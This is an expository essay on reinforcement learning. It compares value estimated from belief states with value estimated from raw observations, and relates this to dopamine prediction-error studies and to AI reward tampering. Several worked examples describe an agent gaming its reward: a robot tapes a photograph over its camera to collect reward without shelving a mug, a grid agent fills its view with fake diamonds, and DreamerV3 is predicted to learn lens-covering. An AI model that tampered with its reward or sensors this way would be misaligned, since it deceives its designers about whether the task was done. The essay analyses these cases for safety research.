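# Value over inferred world states versus raw observations in learning agents

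## States, observations, beliefs, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do from reward, by trial and error. The agent may be a backgammon program, a robot or an animal. The theory grew out of experiments on animal conditioning, and neuroscientists now use it as a model of how brains learn. In most versions, the agent improves by predicting how much reward is coming and correcting the prediction when it proves wrong. It can base the prediction on what its sensors currently register or on its best guess about the state of the world that produced those readings. The difference matters to neuroscientists, who want to know what dopamine neurons compute, and to AI safety researchers, who worry about machines that learn to produce their own reward instead of doing their tasks.

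### One observation, two states

A dog learns that when her owner picks up the leash, a walk usually follows. Suppose the owner also keeps his car keys under the leash. He may now lift it to take her out, or to get his keys and drive off without her, and at that moment the two cases look identical to the dog. The example comes from Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*.

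An *observation* is what reaches the agent's sensors at one moment, such as the sight of the leash leaving its hook. The *state* of the environment is everything about it that affects what happens next, which here includes the owner's intention. The dog cannot see the intention, so it is a *hidden state*. People deal with hidden states too. Saturday morning looks much like Friday morning from bed, but few people get up and go to the office. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) point out in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* that nobody relearns the value of going to work every weekend. People know that the state has changed, and they already know what to do in the new one.

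A Markov decision process models an agent that always knows which state it is in. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore the past. In a *partially observable decision problem*, the agent can't observe the state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) models this by adding a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

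Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot finding its way around an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot reacts only to its latest observation, it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Adding a little randomness to its choices helps, because it will sometimes do the right thing by luck, but to act well it needs a memory of what it has done and seen.

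### Belief states and Bayes' rule

Instead of storing its full history, the agent can keep a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states given everything it has observed and done. If it computes these probabilities correctly, the rest of its history adds no information about the current state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Kaelbling and colleagues accordingly split the agent into a state estimator that updates the belief and a policy that turns the belief into an action.

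Keeping only the most probable state is simpler and sometimes good enough, but it discards the agent's uncertainty. Suppose a robot is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. It should go and read a sign to find out which, but it would have no reason to if it had kept only "fourth floor".

Bayes' rule gives the update. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

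$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief for the possible effects of the action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Back to the dog. Let walks and drives be equally common when the leash comes off the hook, so that her belief in a walk starts at 0.5. Before he leaves, the owner glances twice, each time either at her or at the clock. Each glance is right 80% of the time: before a walk he looks at the dog with probability 0.8, before a drive with probability 0.2, and the second glance is independent of the first once the state is fixed. The state does not change between glances and the dog only watches, so the sum reduces to her old belief. He looks at her:

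$$b(\text{walk}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

He looks at her again:

$$b(\text{walk}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.80}{0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

The second glance is the same observation as the first, but it leaves her with a different belief. If he had looked at the clock the second time, the two glances would have cancelled out and returned her belief to 0.5.

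The agent's actions also affect its belief. In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is in a row of four squares. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each non-goal square. Its moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way. After it tries to go east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the three squares, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second try with the same result, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although it has seen only identical squares, the agent now has good reason to think it is against the eastern wall.

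All this requires a *world model*, a learned representation of how the environment works and what state it is in, to supply the $T$ and $O$ in the formula. Hennig and colleagues doubt that animals can always acquire one, and note that an exact belief covers every state in the environment, including those with no bearing on reward. They therefore trained small recurrent neural networks (networks that feed their own past activity back in as input) only to predict reward, in two tasks first given to mice, in which an odour comes before a drop of liquid. The networks were given no description of the hidden states, yet their prediction errors came to match almost exactly those of a model with explicit beliefs. A linear readout of the networks' activity recovered 61% of the variance in the correct beliefs in one task and 67% in the other.

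Before training, the same readout already recovered 38% and 41%, so part of the resemblance appears in any network that has some memory. The rest came from learning to predict reward. An agent can thus use something close to a belief state without having a part designed to compute one. When a brain or a program behaves as if it held beliefs, we can't tell from its behaviour alone how it does so.

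### Reward, value and utility

Three words for "how good" run through both literatures, and everyday language mixes them up.

The *reward signal* is the momentary quantity that trains the agent's predictions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy problem throughout, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, the number that actually reaches the agent, from the intended reward, the number that would encourage the task the designer had in mind. In a real system, the observed reward depends on sensors that collect information, a program that turns it into a number, and sometimes a channel through which people can revise the program.

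A *value estimate* is the total future reward the agent expects from its current situation. The usual definition discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. When a diamond is one push away from an empty goal area, the current reward is zero but the value is high.

A *utility function* is a rule for scoring outcomes that an agent uses to compare plans. Everitt and colleagues draw decision problems as causal diagrams, in which utility nodes mark what the agent is trying to maximize. In their diagrams of ordinary reinforcement learning, those nodes are the rewards, so the best plan has the highest expected total reward. A designer could instead build an agent that scores a plan by how many diamonds it expects the plan to leave in the goal area, whatever number the reward program reports.

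Reward, value and utility are different things, but the difference is easy to miss because the two agents will mostly choose the same plans as long as everything works. Suppose the counting program jams and reports ten diamonds at every step. The observed reward is now ten. The value estimate was too low when the jam began, and it rises over the following steps to match. The utility function that scores diamonds stays the same, because it is not a prediction that the reported counts could prove wrong. An agent may also have no separate utility function. Many simple learners just take the action with the highest value estimate.

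### The temporal-difference error

Waiting until all the reward is in before correcting a prediction would be slow. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, corrects each prediction by the next one. The agent computes the *reward prediction error*

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

where $r$ is the reward that has just arrived. If reward plus new prediction comes to more than the old prediction, $\delta$ is positive and the agent raises the old value by a small fraction of it. If it comes to less, the agent lowers it. When $\delta$ averages zero, the predictions have nothing left to learn.

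The formula leaves open what $V$ is a function of. The simplest choice is the current observation: the agent keeps one number for "he looked at me" and another for "he looked at the clock". The alternative is the belief state. The agent then keeps a number $w(s)$ for each hidden state and averages them by probability,

$$V(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,w(s)$$

which is the scheme that Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, describe: state-specific reward predictions, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Learning works as before, except that each state's number moves in proportion to how probable the agent took that state to be.

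A walk brings a reward of 1 and a drive a reward of 0, and everything happens so quickly that $\gamma$ can be 1. For the dog that uses only the latest glance, the value of each kind of glance is the average reward that has followed it, which is 0.8 for a look at her and 0.2 for a look at the clock. For the dog that uses beliefs, $w(\text{walk})$ is 1 and $w(\text{drive})$ is 0, so her prediction equals her probability of a walk. On this morning the owner looks at her twice and then they go out.

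| Moment | $V$ from the latest observation | Error | $V$ from the belief state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leash leaves the hook | 0.50 | | 0.50 | |
| First look at the dog | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Second look at the dog | 0.80 | 0 | 0.94 | +0.14 |
| Walk begins | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.06 |

The errors add up to 0.5 in both cases because the reward was 1 and both dogs began by expecting 0.5, but the errors occur at different times. The repeated glance doesn't change the first dog's prediction, since she has one value for it and is already using it. The second dog's prediction rises again at the repeated glance, so the walk surprises her less.

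The two dogs' predictions differ more when the two looks conflict. If the second look is at the clock, the first dog's prediction drops from 0.8 to 0.2, as though the earlier look had never happened, giving an error of −0.6. The second dog's prediction drops from 0.8 to 0.5, an error of −0.3. If the walk then happens, the errors are +0.8 for the first dog and +0.5 for the second.

(The 0.8 in the first dog's column is a small simplification. If she learned her values from the errors themselves, with one number for each kind of glance, they would settle nearer 0.68 and 0.32, because her target after the first glance is the value of whichever glance comes next. Her error at a repeated glance would be zero all the same.)

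Differences like these make the question open to experiment, because someone who could record only the errors could tell which dog was which. In the belief column, the worth of walks and drives, given by the numbers $w$, stayed the same during the morning while the belief changed, much as on a Saturday.

### Why neuroscientists read dopamine as this error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release over wide areas of the brain. These neurons fire at a slow, steady rate, interrupted by brief bursts and pauses (*phasic* activity) that resemble $\delta$. Suppose a monkey sees a light and a second later gets a drop of juice worth 1. Before it has learned anything, $V$ is zero throughout, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = +1, and the neurons burst at the juice. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the +1 error occurs at the light,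 and so does the burst. The juice now gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a fully expected drop leaves the firing rate unchanged. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error at the usual time is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons pause. If their firing simply tracked reward, they would burst at every drop, trained or not, and the pause would be hard to explain. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made the comparison in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the recordings behind it behaved this way.

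A match between a formula and a recording does not prove that the brain learns from the signal. An effect called blocking provides better evidence. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and a light is then added to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the tone leaves no error to learn from. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light-sensitive proteins to switch on rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue.

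Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also list many results it does not cover. Dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error. The pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Dopamine also takes part in learning with little or no reward, which is harder to explain as an error purely about value. They expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to drop it. The account remains the usual starting point for studying what reward predictions depend on. The evidence that animals use belief states comes largely from recordings that the account fits only if $V$ is a function of $b$, and Hennig and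 colleagues call that evidence suggestive but indirect.

### The question

*Wireheading* is the direct stimulation of one's own reward mechanism, and the word goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. *Reward tampering* is a broader term for an agent gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task.

Writers on AI safety argue that agents have a reason to tamper with signals if they value the signals themselves, but not if they value states of the world. The dopamine recordings suggest that animals predict reward from inferred states. Together, these claims do not establish that animals, or machines designed the same way, have some protection against tampering, because the dog with beliefs and the dog without them differ only in $V$. Both receive the same $r$ from the same source, and the table does not cover how a dog would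 compare plans if she could make them. Whether predicting reward from inferred states gives an agent any reason to leave its reward process alone may depend on where the reward comes from and how the agent judges its plans.

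## Three senses in which an agent can value a state rather than a signal

"Valuing states" can refer to at least three separate properties of an agent. In one sense, the dog that predicts from its beliefs can be said to value states of the world, while the dog that goes by its latest glance values observations. AI safety writers who want machines to value states usually mean something else.

### Input, source and standard

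The *input* to a value estimate is whatever $V$ is a function of, such as the current observation or the belief state. The two dogs differ only in their input, and people can differ in the same way. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines two friends playing tic-tac-toe, one of them new to the game. They play for the same point but predict it from different inputs. The experienced player may keep track of the board and of who has been winning lately, while the beginner may rely partly on her friend's face, which winces slightly when she has made a mistake.

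The *source* of the reward is whatever the number $r$ depends on. Aronowitz notes that reinforcement learning treats reward as a number attached to a moment in time. The number does not describe the situation that produced it, so a designer can change an agent's reward and its representation of the world independently.

The *standard* is what the agent scores when it compares plans. It can score the signal it expects to receive or the state it expects to bring about. For agents that never compare plans, one has to look at what training makes them more likely to do.

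Input and source can differ even though the reward, like an observation, reaches the agent from outside. The usual belief update takes in only actions and observations, and *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* points out that this leaves out the reward. A designer could include it. A robot that can't see its work but has just received a reward has learned something about how the work went, and it could use the reward as evidence about the state as well as a target for its predictions. That would improve the input without changing where the reward comes from.

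### The covered camera

A robot has to put a mug on a high shelf. A camera points at the shelf, and both the robot and a reward program receive its picture. In the evening the program sends the robot a reward of 1 if the picture shows a mug on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. The robot's grip is poor, so an attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The robot could instead cover the lens with a photograph of a mug on that shelf, and it would then receive a reward of 1 every time.

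An agent that scores the signal it expects to receive works out

$$E[r \mid \text{try}] = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad E[r \mid \text{cover}] = 1$$

and covers the lens. An agent that gives 1 to a mug on the shelf and 0 to a mug anywhere else gets 0.6 for trying and 0 for covering, so it tries. The robot could also do both.

| Plan | Expected signal | Expected state |
|---|---|---|
| Try to shelve the mug | 0.6 | 0.6 |
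| Cover the lens | 1 | 0 |
| Try, then cover the lens | 1 | 0.6 |

The top row contains the same number twice. While the camera is accurate and the robot leaves it alone, nobody could tell which standard the robot uses by watching it practise its grip. The robot that scores signals would cover the lens whenever the photograph's probability $p$ of fooling the program was above 0.6, while the other robot's calculation doesn't include $p$.

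In the bottom row, the robot that scores states gets 0.6 whether or not it covers the lens afterwards, so it is indifferent to covering it. That changes if the robot may try again after a failure but needs the camera to find the mug. With a clear lens, it now succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, but if it covers the lens after the first attempt, the probability stays at 0.6. The need to see can also restrain an agent that scores signals. Everitt and colleagues observe that such an agent has less to gain from falsifying a picture it still needs for its own decisions, and that this restraint disappears if the reward program has a separate camera.

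Their own version of the problem uses the grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in part of its view and stays in that part as the agent moves. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

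### Perfect beliefs and a reward from the camera

Suppose the robot's inference is flawless. Its belief state covers where the mug is and whether the lens is clear, and its probabilities always follow Bayes' rule. The reward program still computes the reward from the picture.

The robot leaves the mug on the table and tapes the photograph over the lens. The camera image now shows a mug on the shelf, but the robot still assigns probability 1 to "mug on the table, lens covered". Bayes' rule uses the robot's last action as well as its latest observation, and after that action the image would look the same wherever the mug was. An observation that is equally likely in every remaining state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

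The reward it can expect in each state is as follows.

| | Lens clear | Lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf | 1 | 1 |
| Mug elsewhere | 0 | 1 |

With experience, the robot's numbers $w(s)$ come to match this table. It estimates the value of trying as 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and the value of covering the lens as $w$(elsewhere, covered) = 1, so it covers the lens, even though it represents the task as undone. In the evening it receives the reward of 1 that it predicted, so the reward prediction error is zero.

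This robot computes value from inferred states, but its reward comes from a signal and it judges plans by a signal. Better inference even makes it better at fooling the program that gives the reward. Suppose the program checks the picture every evening, a real mug stays on the shelf, and a taped photograph of one falls off overnight half the time. A robot that predicts reward from the latest picture expects the same reward tomorrow in both cases, because both pictures show a mug on the shelf. The robot with beliefs expects a reward of 1 if it believes the mug is real and 0.5 if it believes the mug is a photograph, so it has a reason to go back and press down the tape.

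Kaelbling and colleagues write the reward in a partially observable problem as $R(s,a)$, a function of the state and the action. The reward in the table above has this form even though it comes from a signal, as does every reward a camera can produce once the state includes the lens. It is therefore more useful to ask which facts change the reward when the others stay the same. When the lens is covered, moving the mug does not change the reward in the table. A reward that depended only on the mug would be 1 across the top row and 0 across the bottom.

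Everitt and colleagues encounter the same issue when they define input tampering. A picture held in front of a camera breaks the relation between the image and the facts that matter for the task, but not the relation between the camera and the world as a whole, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Someone therefore has to specify which facts matter.

The input still limits what the agent can care about. A robot whose only states are "picture with a mug" and "picture without a mug" can't score a real mug above a photographed one, whatever its designer intended. Aronowitz claims more broadly that part of what people value lies in how they divide up the possibilities. Her example is Masha, who has given up religious Judaism and its dietary laws but still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. If Aronowitz is right, a person's standard for plans can't be fully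 separated from the states they use to think about them. The robot example relies only on the narrower point that an agent must be able to tell two states apart before it can prefer one, and even then it may not prefer the one its designer wanted.

### Beliefs as summaries of observations

A sceptic could object that an agent that values belief states still values only its history of observations, not the state of the world. If $h$ is the agent's history of observations and actions and $b(h)$ is the belief state it calculates from that history, then $V(b(h))$ is a function of $h$.

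The mathematics is correct. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about rewards, arguing that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a reward function defined on the whole history can capture any task that one defined on beliefs can. The same holds for the robot that scores states, because it also calculates its expectation that a plan will put the mug on the shelf from its history, using its world model.

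But different functions can give the same history different scores. Suppose that in one history the robot lifted the mug onto the shelf, in another it taped up the photograph, and in both its latest observation is the same image of a mug on the shelf. A score based only on the latest observation is 1 for both histories. A score equal to the robot's probability that the mug is on the shelf is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The sceptic has shown that this second score can be written as a function of histories, but not that all such functions are equivalent.

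At the extreme, such a rule can specify every move. Everitt and colleagues note that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward exists that the agent receives only while following that policy. In their grid, the agent would receive reward only if it took one step up, stepped to the right and then stopped. A designer who could write that rule could program the steps directly, so the argument is mainly useful as a proof that a suitable function of the history exists.

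The practical difference between the agents lies in which changes to the world would raise their scores. Everitt and colleagues analyse this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to the reward. If the reward comes from the picture, two paths lead there:

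$$\text{action} \to \text{mug} \to \text{picture} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{photograph} \to \text{picture} \to \text{reward}$$

If the robot scores the mug itself, its actions affect the score through the mug, not through the photograph. The camera can still matter, because what the robot sees now affects what it does next. When an observation can affect the score only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to interfere with the observation is to make it more informative. For example, the robot might wipe a dirty lens to find a dropped mug, and the 0.84 above reflects that benefit.

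These diagrams can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. They also assume that someone has built an agent whose score depends on the mug. They still answer the sceptic's objection, because even if the two robots have identical histories and beliefs, taping up the photograph raises the score of only one of them.

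### Valuing a belief and valuing what it is about

The robot's belief about the mug and the mug itself are different things too, and an agent could value either. Sometimes they come apart.

| What happens | Picture shows a mug on the shelf | Robot's probability that it is there | Mug on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot shelves the mug and looks | yes | 1 | yes |
| The robot tapes up a photograph | yes | 0 | no |
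| The robot's attempt fails, but before it looks someone else secretly tapes up a photograph | yes | nearly 1 | no |
| The camera breaks, and someone else later shelves the mug | no | nearly 0 | yes |

A robot that wanted to be confident that the mug was on the shelf could get what it wanted by being fooled, unlike a robot that wanted the mug to be on the shelf. But both robots must choose using only their beliefs, so it is hard to see how an agent could value the mug's location rather than its own belief about it.

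In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) tentatively suggests that the difference is whether the agent scores an action by its evaluation before or after taking it. Suppose the robot could hire someone to tape up the photograph and then erase its own memory of the deal. If it scores this plan by how confident it will be this evening that the mug is in the right place, the score is nearly 1. If it uses its current beliefs to predict where the mug will be this evening, it predicts the table, and the plan scores 0. In the second case, the robot uses its current beliefs as evidence about the outcome and treats the belief it will hold afterwards as just another effect of the plan.

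For ordinary plans the two methods agree, and probability theory explains why. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals its present one:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid \text{plan})\, b_o(\text{mug}) = \Pr(\text{mug} \mid \text{plan})$$

Here $b_o(\text{mug})$ is the probability the robot will assign to the mug being on the shelf after it observes $o$. Suppose the robot tries to shelve the mug and then checks with a blurry camera that is right 80% of the time. With probability 0.56 the picture seems to show the mug in place, and the robot's belief rises from 0.60 to 0.86. With probability 0.44 the picture seems to show an empty shelf, and its belief falls to 0.27. The average is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27, which is 0.60 again, so the robot can't expect to become more optimistic just by looking. The two methods give different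 answers when a plan interferes with the updating, as the memory erasure does. That kind of manipulation is a danger for any agent that scores its own later beliefs.

They can also differ when the agent attaches worth to some feature of the belief, such as how certain it is. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, set out this case. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem Kaelbling and colleagues describe.) In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for being in a belief state is an average of the rewards for the states it covers:

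$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$$

The belief has no worth of its own in this formula. It only supplies the weights. Araya-López and colleagues then allow $\rho$ to be other functions of the belief, among them a measure of certainty that information theorists call negative entropy:

$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s) \log_2 b(s)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. With two states, "on the shelf" and "elsewhere", the measure is 1 when the agent is sure of either and 0 when it thinks they are equally likely. A robot that has tried to shelve the mug but hasn't looked has a belief of 0.6, which earns about 0.03. If it looks through a reliable camera, it becomes certain one way or the other and earns 1. If it sweeps everything off the shelf with its arm, it also becomes certain, and it also earns 1. A robot that valued the mug would score these plans 0.6 and 0.

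Rewarding certainty can make sense when a designer wants information but hasn't yet decided how to use it, as in the surveillance and exploration problems that Araya-López and colleagues consider. They note that an agent can learn where a hidden object is without seeing it, by searching everywhere else, and that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect this discovery. They acknowledge the objection that information is always a means to some other end, which a well-posed problem would reward instead, but reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it.

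Phrases like "belief-based reward" don't distinguish an agent that aims for a true state of affairs from one that aims for a pleasing belief. Tomasik uses the term for an agent whose reward is defined by what it believes the world is like. He contrasts it with an agent that models the world only to get better at collecting simple rewards, such as the dots in Pac-Man or the taste of sugar. He allows for cases in between. A sense of taste is itself a crude model of what food contains, and a good artificial sweetener can make that model wrong. An animal that could read the ingredients label would have a better one. Which of the two aims an agent with belief-based reward has still depends on how it scores its plans. The same is true of the artificial agents that some AI safety researchers propose, whose reward would be computed from their beliefs.

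### A working example: DreamerV3

Some agents estimate value from inferred states, although their training reward is just the number they receive. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one such agent, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations or a training curriculum.

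DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks that train together. The world model compresses each input, such as an image of the game, into a compact code $z$. It also keeps a running summary $h$ of what has happened so far, including the agent's past actions. Together, $h$ and $z$ make up the *latent state*. The world model uses this state to predict the next code and the reward, and to reconstruct the original input. The critic estimates the total future reward expected from a latent state, and the actor uses the latent state to pick actions.

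The actor and the critic learn largely from imagined experience. Starting from a remembered situation, the world model and the actor generate 16 steps of latent states, actions and predicted rewards, and the critic estimates what would come after that. If an action leads to a higher return than the critic expected, training makes the actor more likely to choose it. The return is

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^\tau r_{t+\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997$$

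so that a reward about 230 steps away still counts for half.

The critic's input is thus a learned state, although DreamerV3 doesn't assign explicit probabilities to a list of possible worlds. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as representative of its type and notes that it improves its policy on sequences of latent states instead of pixels. The environment supplies the reward. In *Minecraft*, the game rewards the agent for items on the way to a diamond, and the reward predictor learns to match the recorded numbers. If those numbers came from a program that inspected a camera image, the learning algorithm would be the same.

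The standard is harder to identify because DreamerV3 doesn't compare plans while it acts. It samples each action from the actor without looking ahead. It comes closest to comparing plans during training, which shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted returns. The world model predicts those returns in terms of the reward signal, so DreamerV3 counts as an agent that scores signals, though it uses the scores to train the actor and not to choose individual actions.

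To separate the world model's contribution from the reward's, Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while preventing either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of inputs from shaping its latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 learns to represent the world mainly by reconstructing its sensory inputs, and the reward predictor then estimates the reward from that representation.

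DreamerV3's design suggests that it could learn to cover the lens if it controlled the robot with the mug, though this is a prediction and not an experimental result. Suppose the robot covers the lens by accident a few times and the evening reward follows. The reward predictor learns to predict a reward of 1 for states with a photograph over the lens. In imagined experience, covering the lens then earns more predicted reward than trying to shelve the mug, so the actor learns to cover it. If the photograph never falls off, the latent state might also stop representing the mug on the table, because no future observation would reveal where the mug is. Everitt and colleagues point out that learning to predict future observations encourages a model to track the state of the task only if some future observation could reveal it.

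If the robot had never covered the lens, the reward predictor would have no examples of what follows, and its guess could be high or low. DreamerV3's training encourages some randomness in its actions, so it might still find the trick by chance. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes how its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* from recorded data alone. An agent that learned to shelve mugs this way could not find the trick by chance during training. Its estimate of what a photograph over the lens would earn would depend on its recordings and on how the model generalized from them to unrecorded cases.

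## Dopamine responses that depend on inferred states

Researchers can read DreamerV3's code to see what its value estimate takes as input, but for an animal they have to infer this from its prediction errors. Neuroscientists deliver the same reward in the same way after different histories and measure how strongly the animal's dopamine neurons respond. If the neurons signal a reward prediction error, a bigger response to the same reward means the animal expected less.

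### A drop of water that may not come

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, studied dopamine responses in mice that smelled an odour and then waited for a drop of water. The wait varied from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds and averaged 2 seconds. In the version of the task where the drop always came, dopamine responses to it were smaller after longer waits, but in the version where it came on 90% of trials, they were larger after longer waits.

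The first pattern makes sense because when a drop is guaranteed, a mouse that has waited 2.6 seconds knows the drop must be about to arrive. In the 90% task, a long wait also suggests that the trial may have no drop.

In this invented example, the wait is divided into five slots. If a drop is coming, it arrives in slots one to five with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. The last three columns assume that no drop has come yet.

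| Slot | Probability of this slot, if a drop is coming | Chance of a drop now, 100% task | Chance of a drop now, 90% task | Belief that a drop is still coming, 90% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the 100% task, if no drop has come before the last slot, the chance of one in that slot is 1. In the 90% task, the trial may instead have no drop at all. Trials with a drop in the last slot make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all trials, and trials with no drop make up 0.10, so the chance of a drop is 0.045/0.145, or about 0.31.

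The chance of a drop now can't explain the recordings by itself, because in the 90% task it rises until the fourth slot. But a value estimate also counts reward that may come later. If $h_k$ is the chance of a drop in slot $k$ when none has come before, the value just before that slot is

$$V_k = h_k + (1-h_k)\,\gamma V_{k+1}$$

and a drop worth 1 produces an error of $1 - V_k$ (leaving out whatever the next trial may bring). With $\gamma = 0.95$ per slot, the errors in the 100% task are 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. In the 90% task they are 0.19, 0.15, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.69.

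As the mouse waits, any drop that is coming gets closer, which raises its value. In the 90% task the mouse also becomes less confident that a drop is coming, which lowers the value and eventually outweighs the first effect. The slight dip at the start of the second series depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, the errors in the 90% task rise throughout, but those in the 100% task are all zero.

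Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, repeated the experiment and tested whether a late drop could be surprising because animals time long intervals less precisely than short ones. Their mice also learned a different odour whose drop, when it came, always came after exactly 2.8 seconds. In the 90% task, that drop produced a smaller response than a drop that came 2.8 seconds after the odour with the variable wait. Imprecise timing can't explain this difference, because the two waits were equally long and so equally hard to time.

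So the mice weren't predicting reward from what they could sense just before the drop, since they could sense very little then in either task. They also weren't simply assuming that the drop would come. It is less clear that they were computing a probability, because once a mouse has smelled the odour, the time it has waited without a drop determines what it should believe. A mouse could in principle make the same predictions without anything resembling Bayes' rule, by learning a separate value for each moment of waiting and no longer timing the wait once a drop arrived.

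### Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex

Starkweather and colleagues ran the 2018 experiment mainly to find out which part of the brain produces the inference. They suspected the medial prefrontal cortex, a frontal area that earlier work had linked to timing. They gave neurons there an engineered receptor that quiets them when the mouse receives the drug salvinorin B. In test recordings, the drug cut the firing rate of more than 60% of the neurons by more than half. The team then recorded dopamine neurons in eight mice, four on each task, on days when the mice received the drug and days when they received salt water.

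The drug made no difference in the 100% task, where later drops still produced smaller responses. In the 90% task, responses no longer grew with the wait. Responses tended to shrink with longer waits in 12 of the 41 neurons recorded without the drug and in 24 of the 47 recorded with it. Most of these individual trends were not statistically significant, but the significant ones shifted in the same direction, from nine growing and one shrinking without the drug to seven growing and nine shrinking with it.

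Silencing this area does not seem to have destroyed the mice's sense of time, because the pattern in the 100% task, which also depends on timing, was not disrupted. The mice also still expected the drop. In the 90% task under the drug, an expected drop produced a response only about 55% as large as an unexpected one. But the mice no longer adjusted that expectation during the wait. The team's modelling favoured a circuit in which the prefrontal cortex passes information about the hidden state to the dopamine system.

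The drug alone wasn't responsible, since mice without the engineered receptor kept the normal pattern. In one mouse on the 100% task, the team recorded from the prefrontal cortex at the same time and confirmed that the drug was working there.

Mice lick at the spout when they expect a drop. The drug, however, did not change their licking on any measure the team used. This may be because the team had silenced only one side of the brain. The experiment therefore connects the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine signal but not to the mice's behavior.

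### Rewards between two familiar sizes

In the next task, the wait for a reward was always the same, so timing it wouldn't help. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes how 11 mice learned that a single odour came before either 1 or 10 microlitres of sugar water. The amount stayed constant for a block of five trials. The same tone marked the start of every block, whichever the amount, so a mouse could identify the block only from its first reward.

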